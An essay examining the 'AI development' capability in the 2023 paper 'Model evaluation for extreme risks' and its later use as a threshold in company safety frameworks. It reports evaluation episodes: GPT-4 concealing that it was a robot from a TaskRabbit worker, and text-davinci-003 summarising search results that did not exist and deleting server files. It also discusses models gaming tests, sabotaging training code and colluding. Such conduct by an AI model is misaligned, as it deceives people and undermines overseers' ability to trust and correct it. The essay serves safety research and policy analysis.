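# AI development as a dangerous capability in "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023)

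## The paper and the people who wrote it

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, proposes testing whether AI models could cause harm on a very large scale. Its 21 authors, led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published it on 25 May 2023. They described what testers should look for and what companies and governments should do with the results, but ran no experiments of their own. One table lists nine abilities that could make a model dangerous. The seventh is "AI development", the ability to build AI systems, adapt existing ones, or speed up the people who do that work. AI companies later included this ability in their safety policies as a threshold that calls for extra safeguards.

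The paper is about general-purpose models. A typical example is GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. OpenAI trained it on an enormous amount of text, and people then used it for translation, programming and much else. Such skills emerge in training. Developers don't program them in one at a time, so they have to find out afterwards what they are.

### Abilities that developers did not plan

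As evidence that this is a real problem, Shevlane and colleagues cited *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. That paper found that large models improve smoothly on average. When developers increase computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the right proportions, the model's overall error falls along a curve they can plot in advance. But individual skills can improve abruptly. Versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any given day. A company could therefore be confident that its next model would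 be better overall without knowing which skills would improve.

Addition is harmless, but the worry was that harmful skills might arrive in the same way. There was already a hint of this in GPT-4. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), the model appears to have started out able to teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons, and OpenAI had to spend significant effort trying to remove the skill. Some abilities also go unnoticed after release. GPT-3 had been out for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step made it much better at some problems. Shevlane and colleagues used the term "capability overhang" for abilities that a model has but the research community has not yet noticed.

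### Extreme risk and the two kinds of test

The authors used "extreme" to mean damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental losses, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. Their examples of such disruption were a war between states, a serious decline in public discourse, and widespread loss of power by people and governments. The category includes harms far short of human extinction. The authors excluded harm from models that are bad at an important job, since existing tests cover that. They also excluded "structural" risks, which depend mostly on how AI interacts with the economy and politics, because testing a model reveals less about them.

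The remaining harms come from either misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to do damage. In misalignment, the model does damage that nobody asked for, because training gave it aims or habits that its developer did not intend. The authors proposed one kind of test for what a model is able to do and another for what it is inclined to do.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model is able to cause extreme harm. The best-known early example is from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team checked whether language models could copy themselves onto new servers, acquire money and avoid shutdown. Beth Barnes of that team explained the method in a talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (2023). The testers wrapped a model in a small program that let it run commands on a server, hand subtasks to fresh copies of itself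 and write out its reasoning. Then they gave it parts of the larger job. In one task, the model had to change the wrapper program's code so that its instructions would include how much more text it could take in. An OpenAI model called text-davinci-003 split this into sensible steps and searched the right file. The search found nothing, but the model wrote a summary of the matches anyway. It also tended to delete all the files on the server.

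GPT-4 did not pass either. ARC found it ineffective at replicating itself, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), though the finding was preliminary because ARC had tested versions earlier than the one OpenAI released and had not given them extra training for the task. In a famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In its hidden reasoning, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes clear that the researchers supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone, which retellings often leave out. The episode is decent evidence that GPT-4 could mislead a person in the course of a task, but not that it could have thought up the scheme itself.

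An alignment evaluation tests what a model is inclined to do, such as whether it would resist being switched off. Asking the model is easy, but its answer may not match what it does when it gets the chance to resist. A tester might therefore stage a convincing opportunity to prevent the shutdown and see what the model does. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build than capability evaluations. Good behaviour has to hold across a huge range of situations, and a model that can recognise a test could behave well only while the test lasts.

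In early 2023 the second kind of test hardly mattered. Barnes said that text-davinci-003 did not refuse when her team tried to get it to do dangerous things, and that the only reason to feel safe was that it was not capable enough. The paper similarly suggests, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. The model need not have every ability itself, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system can supply what is missing.

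### What the results were for

Shevlane called the scheme an early warning system in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023), Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper. Much of the paper deals with four areas where people should act on the warnings.

Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller or older models to try to forecast what the new one will be able to do. It would then repeat the tests on the new model at intervals during the run. Bad enough results would justify delaying or pausing the run. The developer could then look for the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model.

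The next decision is whether to release the model, and to whom. The authors wanted outside researchers and independent auditors to test it alongside the company's own staff, and they wanted release to be gradual, with testing continuing afterwards. A developer with a worrying result could cancel the release, or limit the number of users, the tools the model can use or the length of time it can act unsupervised. Anthropic limited access in this way in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos Preview model only to a handpicked group of technology and security companies because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In its own tests, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when given network access and explicit instructions.

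Shevlane and colleagues added, in one sentence, that a company might need to test a model before using it internally, notably as a coding assistant for its own AI researchers. This matters a good deal for AI development because a model can speed up AI research without being released.

The other two areas are transparency and security. Developers would report alarming results to one another and regulators, share risk assessments before release, and publish findings that other scientists could build on. They would also guard against theft of the model by outsiders, against their own staff, and against the model itself, for example by restricting its network access and requiring two people to authorise any change to the systems it runs on.

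This leaves open how bad a result has to be before a company must stop. ARC tested GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude and did not find the dangerous capabilities it was looking for. *Coordinated Pausing*, a later proposal for developers to halt certain work together, says it remained unclear what developers should do if a future test did find such capabilities.

### The nine capabilities

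The authors described their list as incomplete. In shortened form, it runs as follows.

| Capability | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Find and exploit flaws in software or hardware, and evade detection once inside a network |
| Deception | Make people believe false statements, or pass for a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
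| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence when many parties are involved |
| Weapons acquisition | Get access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans of many steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build AI systems, adapt existing ones, or make the people who build them more productive |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in use, and know facts about itself and its surroundings |
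| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money, and run other AI systems on rented computers |

The authors wrote that most of the dangerous capabilities they listed are offensive, meaning that they help someone exert influence or threaten security. Others, such as situational awareness, would help a misaligned model escape human oversight. The authors did not assign AI development to either group, and it fits neither well because building an AI system does not directly harm anyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, a summary for lay readers, listed building more capable AIs, along with self-replication and long-term planning, among the abilities that would amplify other risks.

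### The authors

The paper has 21 authors from 12 institutions. Ten worked at Google DeepMind, including Shevlane, Allan Dafoe, who is named last, and Mary Phuong, who led a project there on testing models for manipulation. Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had been the contact author for the study that contains the addition example.

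The other eight came from outside the three companies. Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Jess Whittlestone was at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Noam Kolt was at the University of Toronto, and Shahar Avin was at Cambridge. Divya Siddarth was at Oxford and the Collective Intelligence Project. The two best known were Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the Mila institute, who had shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Paul Christiano of ARC.

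The authors acknowledge that some of their thinking came out of two events in February 2023: an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. Leung organised the workshop with Anne le Roux and Steven Adler. At OpenAI, Adler led his team's evaluations for dangerous capabilities and for the ability to do useful AI research, according to MATS's profile *Steven Adler*.

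Staff of three competing companies and outside academics agreed on a list of dangers and a way of looking for them. This agreement had some value in a year when the companies were becoming more secretive about their models. But the authors signed as individuals, and no company promised to run the tests or to stop if a model failed them. The recommendations are phrased as things developers "should" do. None of the three chief executives was an author, but five days later all three signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Bengio signed it too.

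### First reactions

Jeremy Kahn of Fortune covered the paper the day after it appeared, in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023). He was less interested in the details than in the continued cooperation on safety between rival laboratories, and doubted how easily that could continue without a government to organise it. He also compared the nine capabilities with the models of the day, and judged that cyberattacks and deception were basically within reach already and that persuasion and planning had begun to appear. He listed building other AI systems among the remaining dangers, without suggesting that any model could yet do it. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that the proposals largely matched what the industry was already asking for, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had done in testimony to the US Senate.

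People who already worried about AI catastrophe were divided over the paper. Zach Stein-Perlman, who posted it to an online forum on AI safety, welcomed it as the first great public account of how testing could help to avert such a catastrophe. The reader who wrote the longest reply called it terrifying. This reader did not believe that a company would shelve a capable model after investing heavily in it, or that anyone could separate the dangerous abilities from the ones customers pay for. In the reader's view, a good programming assistant that can also act on its own is most of the way to being an automated hacker. Someone else answered that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 to improve its alignment and that Anthropic had held back Claude. Anthropic's later handling of Mythos Preview partly supports both views. The company kept the model from the public but supplied it to selected customers, which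 is roughly how the sceptic expected dangerous models to get out.

A third reader was disappointed that the paper discussed delaying or pausing a risky training run but never cancelling one. Stein-Perlman later thought the paper had aged well, except for its confidence in alignment evaluations. He wrote that such tests could not provide much evidence against catastrophic misalignment, and that until better ones existed, it would be safer to assume that a model with dangerous capabilities was misaligned and to control it accordingly.

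## Why the paper counted AI development as a dangerous capability

The AI development entry has three sentences, each describing a different way a model could contribute to harm. The model might build new AI systems "from scratch", including dangerous ones. It might adapt existing models to do better on "tasks relevant to extreme risks". It might also work as an assistant that makes people who build "dual use AI capabilities" (ones useful for both good and harmful purposes) significantly more productive. Shevlane and colleagues did not elaborate on the entry, so the reasoning behind it has to come from other parts of their paper.

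### Building, adapting and assisting

Building an AI system from scratch involves gathering data, writing the training code, running the training and fixing what goes wrong. If a model can do this, the system it builds may have skills the model lacks and may not have the same restraints. As an invented example, suppose a criminal group has a general-purpose model that is bad at finding security flaws in power station software. The group asks the model to collect thousands of published flaws and train a smaller, specialist system on them, then uses that system to attack the grid. A misaligned model might build the same system without being asked, if doing so would help it pursue an aim of its own.

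Adapting an existing model is cheaper than training a new one, because somebody else has already paid for most of the training. Safety testers adapt models to find out what they can do, either by rewording their instructions or by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further on a small set of chosen examples. In a different part of the paper, on the hazards of safety testing, Shevlane and colleagues described these techniques and warned that a bad actor could borrow them, and that a dataset for testing a dangerous skill could also be used to teach that skill. A model that was good at AI development could adapt models in these ways itself.

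Turning a useful system to a harmful purpose can be quite easy. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a policy paper that shares seven authors with this one, describes an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be at least as toxic. People made that change, but in a hypothetical case, a model makes a similar one by downloading a free chatbot, writing several hundred versions of a training set, and keeping the version that makes the chatbot best at spreading a false story about an epidemic. A hostile government then runs thousands of copies of the chatbot.

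Anderljung and colleagues also proposed that a general model should count as "frontier AI", and so as a candidate for regulation, if someone could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk in even one narrow field. The AI development entry instead covers the model that does the fine-tuning.

The harm is harder to trace when a model only helps people get more done as they build AI systems, because the entry refers only to "actors", which could mean a terrorist group or an ordinary company. For example, a biotechnology firm might expect to spend three years on a system for designing proteins, but finish in one with the help of an AI assistant. If its security staff had also planned on three years, a thief could copy the system before they finished protecting it, even though neither the assistant nor its users had done anything malicious.

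Shevlane gave a narrower version in Google DeepMind's announcement. He wrote that future models might fine-tune and operate other high-risk AI systems on cloud computing platforms, or help people do so, and called this plausible but uncertain. He did not mention building systems from scratch.

### A reconstruction of the argument

The paper gives no specific argument for this entry. The argument below is a reconstruction from remarks the authors made separately.

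"Model evaluation for extreme risks" starts from the heuristic that a model is highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment (italics in the original). A tester who applies the heuristic supposes that someone will misuse the model, or that the model has harmful aims, and asks whether its abilities would then be enough, without asking how likely misuse is.

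"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also notes that people and other AI systems can supply abilities that a model lacks. A diagram in the paper shows harmful use of those abilities coming from a misaligned model, a malicious user or both. The paper says the riskiest scenarios will probably combine several dangerous capabilities, and leaves the worst combinations for later research to identify.

A model that lacks a dangerous ability may still be able to build or adapt another system that has it. For example, a model that does badly on a test of hacking skills might be able to produce a system that hacks well. A low score on one of the other eight capabilities is therefore less reassuring when the model is good at AI development. The authors made a related point when they listed the limitations of testing, noting that a model might use other models as tools, including ones released in the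 future, and so become more capable than it was when tested. A model that can do AI development could build such tools itself, even if nobody released them.

This argument is easier to accept than I. J. Good's much older one about machines that design better machines (discussed below), because it requires the process to happen only once rather than many times. It does depend on resources, though, because training a large AI system takes a great deal of computing power, and a model with the necessary skills may have no way of getting it. Adapting a free model takes far less, so it is the more plausible danger from outsiders. Inside an AI company, the computers and data are already available. Skill in AI engineering also has limits, since a model that is only as good as today's engineers won't manage to train a dangerous ability into a system if doing so is very hard in any system.

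One objection is that AI development is ordinary, useful work, much of which now involves AI. In May 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude model had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software (reported in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). It seems odd to put such an ability in the same table as acquiring weapons. Shevlane and colleagues left out browsing the internet and understanding text because these are useful for almost everything, even though both could contribute to extreme harm. By that reasoning, they could have left out AI development too.

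The heuristic is conditional, which answers much of this objection. A skill with mostly innocent uses, such as a chemist's, can still be enough for a disaster in the wrong hands. In the paper, calling a model highly dangerous means that a developer needs very strong controls against misuse, and very strong assurance about the model's behaviour, before deploying it, so the label is not a ban. AI development can also create a system with new dangerous skills, which browsing the internet does not do by itself.

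The objection is stronger against the sentence about assistants. The heuristic is about abilities that would *suffice* for extreme harm, and making programmers more productive falls far short of that. Read loosely, the sentence covers any good coding assistant, and a warning that broad doesn't help anyone decide which models need special care. The problem remains, and Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to tell routine AI development from the self-improving kind and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Asking about configurations seems right to the extent that the danger depends on what people let a model do. The same model could be harmless when it corrects a student's code and dangerous when it runs a company's training experiments with little supervision. So the heuristic is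 a good reason to put AI development on the list, but it doesn't settle how much of the ability should count as dangerous.

### Models at work inside the company

Much of the paper concerns the decision to release a model. The paper treats release as greatly increasing a model's exposure to the outside world, and therefore the possible risk. This reasoning applies poorly to AI development, because a model can do that work without being released to customers.

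The paper comes closest to dealing with this in its advice on internal use, where it advises that a company might have to test its researchers' coding assistant for both dangerous capabilities and alignment before they start using it. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of the ability to insert subtle vulnerabilities into code. The same worry appears in the entry for cyber-offense, which mentions that a coding assistant might plant bugs for later use. In both places they were thinking of sabotage, and they did not say that a company should test a model because it might speed up the company's own research.

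The two concerns are related, though the paper does not connect them. If researchers use a model to write the code that trains the next model, a flaw in that code could change how the next model behaves. The paper lists collusion with other AI systems against human interests among the behaviours that alignment evaluations should look for, and a model that helps to build those systems has an unusually good opportunity to collude with them. This was a fairly remote concern in 2023. By September 2026, an OpenAI employee was saying that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments under human direction (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*).

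So it matters whether alignment evaluations work. Shevlane et al. relied on them for the "very strong assurance" that a highly dangerous model will behave as intended. The later forum commenter objected that such tests give little evidence against catastrophic misalignment, and Shevlane et al. had already conceded some of this. They worried that models might recognise a test, and that if developers keep rejecting models that fail, the field could come to favour training methods that produce deceptive ones. They proposed testing in many different settings, setting traps that tempt the model to misbehave, and examining its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

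This objection is hard to answer for AI development. A staged chance to escape shutdown gives a result immediately, but sabotage in training code may show up only in the next model's behaviour, perhaps months later. The tester would then have to work out whether it was sabotage or an ordinary mistake. The tests still have some use because a model that fails gives its developer a clear reason to stop, but passing proves little.

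The comment's alternative was to assume the model is misaligned and control it accordingly. The heuristic is compatible with this, since it already assumes misalignment, but the decision about when to apply controls then depends almost entirely on the capability result. A company that plans to treat its research assistant as a possible saboteur needs a clear idea of how much skill in AI development is dangerous to know when to start.

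### What the entry leaves out

The paper sets no threshold for how capable a model must be at AI development to count as dangerous. The only indication of degree is the word "significantly" in the sentence about productivity. The other eight entries have no numerical limits either, but the lack of one matters more here because almost any model that can write code has a little of this ability. Companies later wrote their own thresholds.

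The paper did not mention a test for AI development either. Its authors listed the early work they knew of on extreme risks. The Alignment Research Center had tested for self-proliferation. OpenAI and outside testers had checked GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was testing manipulation, partly with a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

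A more surprising omission is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that develop their own successors without people. Salvaggio traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design even better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The entry covers building new AI systems from scratch, which could include a successor, but it doesn't mention that successor building another. As Scribner points out, self-improvement is not dangerous by itself. The fear is of self-improvement together with rogue AI agents and a lack of human control, which is much the same combination of ability and misalignment that Shevlane and colleagues used for every other danger.

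"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also did not explain what kind of danger AI development is. Depending on what the model builds, AI development could serve an attack or help a model evade oversight, but the paper did not give it as an example of either. Anderljung and colleagues left it out of their own short list of dangerous capabilities, which were designing biological or chemical weapons, spreading personalised disinformation, causing catastrophic harm through hacking, and evading human control. They said the list was only a few salient possibilities, so the omission does not mean they rejected AI development as a danger. Still, it does not seem to have been among the first dangers that came to mind, even though the two papers shared many authors.

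The most serious gap comes from the paper's exclusion of structural risks, which depend mostly on how AI interacts with the economy and politics. Faster AI progress is largely a risk of this kind. Suppose three rival companies all have excellent AI research assistants, and each starts releasing a new generation of models every six months instead of every two years. Even if no one misuses the assistants and they all behave perfectly, governments and safety researchers have a quarter of the time to prepare for each generation. The paper warns that a company which learns it is falling behind might sacrifice safety to catch up, but it raises this as a hazard of sharing test results and does not connect it with AI development.

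The paper's scope therefore includes a criminal who uses a model to build a weapon, or a misaligned model that builds a dangerous successor, but excludes most of the danger from an overall acceleration of AI progress. If a test showed that a model makes researchers twice as productive, the danger would still depend on whether their experiments have to wait for computing power and whether safety researchers speed up as well.

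## How the capability became a threshold in company safety frameworks

Companies have since tried to decide how much of a dangerous ability is too much and what to do at that point. They have published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie levels of ability to safeguards.

### From an ability to a rule

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains how Google DeepMind set thresholds in its first framework. The company identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capability the model would need to play a part in them. Google calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level. It then runs "early warning evaluations", tests that a model should pass some time before it reaches the threshold. Once a model passes, Google applies safeguards, mainly protection against theft and limits on how people can use the model.

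The tests need that head start because the company runs them only periodically. Under version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test a model again after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a single measure that combines computing power, data, model size and better algorithms. The tests therefore had to be ones that a model would pass while it was still at least one such interval short of the threshold.

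Google set two thresholds for AI development. A model would reach the lower one if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. If a model passed the early tests for this ability, Google would have to tighten its security before the model reached the threshold. If the tighter security was not ready in time, Google would pause development or deployment, or take a milder step, such as writing more precise tests.

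OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, while those at the Critical level need them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI had to apply the stricter rule in August 2026, but for hacking rather than AI development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also required stricter isolation and monitoring for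 work with Astra, and some of that work continued. In November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

The rule raised OpenAI's costs, since the company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing bill for running the models it covers. But the company itself decides when its safeguards are good enough to end a halt of this kind.

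### The definitions in force

Google published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. OpenAI's threshold definitions date from April 2025 but may soon change, because the company is rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still using them on 17 November 2026, when it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* with a section on "High AI Self-Improvement". Anthropic sets its threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Amazon in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*.

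The table gives each definition in shortened form, with the part of the AI development entry that it most resembles.

| Threshold | Definition | Closest part of the 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has risen substantially above historical rates | Helping developers |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Building AI systems |
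| OpenAI, High | The model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Helping developers |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it brings a new model generation in one fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Building AI systems, though the speed could also come from helping developers |
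| Anthropic | AI makes two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year | Building AI systems or helping developers |
| Amazon | The model can fully replace human researchers | Building AI systems |

Some of these definitions describe what the model can do, and others describe how fast the whole field or company moves. Among the speed definitions, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, OpenAI's is a fivefold increase, and Google's in 2024 was a tripling of algorithmic progress alone. Google's and Anthropic's would be equivalent if half of all AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, because tripling the algorithmic half alone would double the total. OpenAI's is much higher on any reading. Its example is a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 completed in four weeks, which implies that such a step would take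 about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

OpenAI also requires that pace to continue for several months. This stops one lucky result from counting, but three months at five times the 2024 speed is already fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate. For this reason, OpenAI calls the speed measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist, but it does not say how to recognise such a model. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical essay, argues that models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI should specify what more the term requires. This seems right. Without a test, the leading indicator can easily become a lagging one, because people will agree that the threshold has been crossed only after the results arrive.

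The automation thresholds at Google and Amazon avoid measuring speed, but they too are open to interpretation. Google's depends on cost, so a model that could do a team's work for ten times what the team costs would not meet it. The threshold was harder to reach in 2024, when the model had to automate the work "at a fraction of human labor costs".

The safeguards differ more than the definitions. Google DeepMind uses a scale from the research organisation RAND to recommend how securely a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, should be protected. It recommends level 3 for models that could accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that could automate it, but only "2+" for all its misuse thresholds, including those for biological weapons and hacking. Google DeepMind (2025) already recommended particularly high security for AI development capabilities in version 2.0 of its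 framework. Google reasons that anyone who steals a model that can automate AI research, and has enough computing power, could soon have capabilities well beyond those in its other thresholds.

Google recommends less security for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's working methods, which someone who stole the weights would not get. It also says that level 4 would do little good unless the whole industry adopted it. Google may accept less than the recommended level, for example if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models. The recommended level is therefore a better guide to how worried Google is than to what it will do.

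### Adapting existing models

No definition in the table covers adapting existing models for tasks relevant to extreme risks, which the 2023 entry included. The closest is OpenAI's description of its self-improvement category, which includes a system's ability to increase its own capability. This could involve fine-tuning, but OpenAI is concerned about a rapid rise in general ability, and its thresholds measure only that.

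In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind counted as part of a model's capabilities anything that foreseeable fine-tuning, or software built around the model, could add. A Google model that someone could easily train to help with biological weapons should therefore meet the biological threshold. But this rule does not cover what a Google model could add to someone else's model. If a criminal used a Google model to make a free model excellent at hacking, Google's cybersecurity threshold would apply only if Google counted this as help with a cyberattack. Its AI development thresholds would not apply, because AI progress as a whole would be no faster.

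The omission follows from Google DeepMind's view of the danger. For most threats, it worries that outsiders might try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. For AI research, it does not expect any other group to try significantly harder than it does, so it uses its own rate of progress as evidence. This is sensible for research at the frontier, but it doesn't work for a group that wants one specialised and dangerous model, since that group may try much harder at that one thing than Google DeepMind would.

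Adaptation would not need its own threshold if every adapted model belonged to a company with a safety framework, because that company's thresholds for weapons and hacking would cover the harm the model could do. But those thresholds don't cover an adapted free model on a criminal's computer.

### What changed after 2023

The 2023 entry is about what a model *could* do, and the first version of Google's framework similarly described a model that "could significantly accelerate AI research". In version 3.1, the acceleration threshold applies to a model that *has been used* to accelerate AI development and has substantially sped up progress. The new wording has an advantage, because a model that does very well on tests may still speed up development very little if experiments have to wait for computing power. Observed acceleration is also better evidence than a prediction based on tests.

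The drawback is that the threshold now comes after the event. Google deals with this by setting "alert thresholds" a little earlier, so that it should know when a model may soon reach the full threshold. It can also base these on its own research progress. But Google has replaced a number with the word "substantially", and it does not say which years the historical rate covers. Google alone will judge whether the threshold has been reached, and these changes give it more discretion in doing so.

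Google DeepMind's reasons for the threshold changed too. In 2024, it described the danger as misuse, in which bad actors get hold of powerful systems because a model helped to build them. It left misaligned AI for a later version. The announcement by Dragan and colleagues was slightly broader, and also mentioned a "rapid and unmanageable escalation" of AI capabilities. By version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind was concerned that models' skill in AI research might reduce society's overall ability to manage the risks of AI. Version 3.1 explicitly includes structural risks, which Shevlane and colleagues had excluded.

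OpenAI also gave self-improvement its own category in April 2025. Its earlier framework had grouped self-improvement with self-replication and acting unsupervised for long periods, under "Model Autonomy". OpenAI explained that a fast, hard-to-track rise in AI capabilities was a distinct and possibly irreversible danger. At the Critical level, it fears that new risks would appear faster than its oversight methods could find them. This danger doesn't require a criminal or a misaligned model, so the new category fills the most serious gap in the 2023 paper's entry on AI development.

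Google has also extended its safeguards to some internal uses of its models. For misuse thresholds, Google requires deployment safeguards only when it releases a model to outsiders. For AI development, it also requires them for what version 3.1 calls high-risk internal deployments, meaning uses by employees that could enable a severe threat. One of Google's two examples is automating AI research. Version 3.0 said "large scale" instead of "high-risk". The change matters because using a model to run experiments for ten researchers could be more dangerous than using it to write emails for ten thousand employees.

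Before such a use begins, a Google governance body must review a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This requirement goes well beyond the 2023 paper's brief advice on internal use. But Google requires these safeguards only for deployment, not for further development of the model.

OpenAI's rules are less consistent on this point. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but lists only security controls for one rated High in self-improvement. It explains that High is a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. Still, it seems backwards to require less for internal use of a model that speeds up AI research than for one that is good at hacking.

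### How much of this came from the paper

The paper appeared a year before Google's framework, but that does not prove it influenced the framework. In version 1.0, Google's note on the policies that informed the framework lists a British government document on safety processes, a post on such policies by the nonprofit METR, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's preparedness work. Neither that note nor the corresponding one in version 3.1 lists the 2023 paper.

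Google DeepMind's links to *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, its announcement of the paper, are better evidence of the paper's influence. Version 1.0 links to the announcement on the page that introduces early warning evaluations. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the framework "builds on our research on evaluating critical capabilities in frontier models", and linked "research" to the same announcement. A second link leads to a 2024 paper in which Google DeepMind ran tests of this kind. Google therefore acknowledged that the framework's tests drew on the paper, but the links don't show that the AI development entry was the reason Google included a threshold for AI research.

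Eight of the paper's ten Google DeepMind authors also appear in the framework's credits. Lewis Ho and Sebastian Farquhar were among the eight people who developed the framework, Dafoe was one of its leaders, and Google thanked Shevlane, Phuong, Iason Gabriel, Will Hawkins and Vijay Bolina for their contributions. They presumably remembered what they had written a year earlier, but the credits do not record who proposed what, and their views may have changed.

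The main alternative source is METR, which grew out of the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center. METR promoted the idea that companies should commit in advance to particular safeguards at particular levels of ability, and Google thanked it for its expertise on such commitments. The 2023 paper lacked this idea. The two lines of work overlapped, though, since the centre's Christiano was an author of the paper. It is likely that a fairly small group of people developed the tests and the commitments together, and that Google's framework drew on both.

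The case is weaker for the other companies. OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy for parallels in its reporting and says Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) resembles the paper's definition of extreme risk, but OpenAI might have chosen such round numbers independently. No one from Amazon co-wrote the paper. People from OpenAI and Anthropic did, but that shows only that people at both companies knew the idea.

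A passage in the EU AI Act resembles the 2023 paper but seems to come from another source, so resemblance alone doesn't establish the paper's influence. Recital 110, part of the explanatory text that precedes the binding articles, mentions risks from models "training other models", which is close to the mention of building AI systems in the paper's entry. But the recital doesn't name the paper. It attributes its list of risks to "international approaches", and its wording on this point nearly repeats a code of conduct that the G7 countries issued in October 2023.

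The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer. Its list of capabilities to consider when identifying risks includes automating AI research and development, alongside deception, long-horizon planning and the ability to recognise a test. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and Anderljung was vice-chair of another. The shared authors and capabilities make influence plausible, but they are weaker evidence than a citation would be. The code does not make AI research automation one of the four risks that companies must always assess, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

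### What the coauthors wrote later

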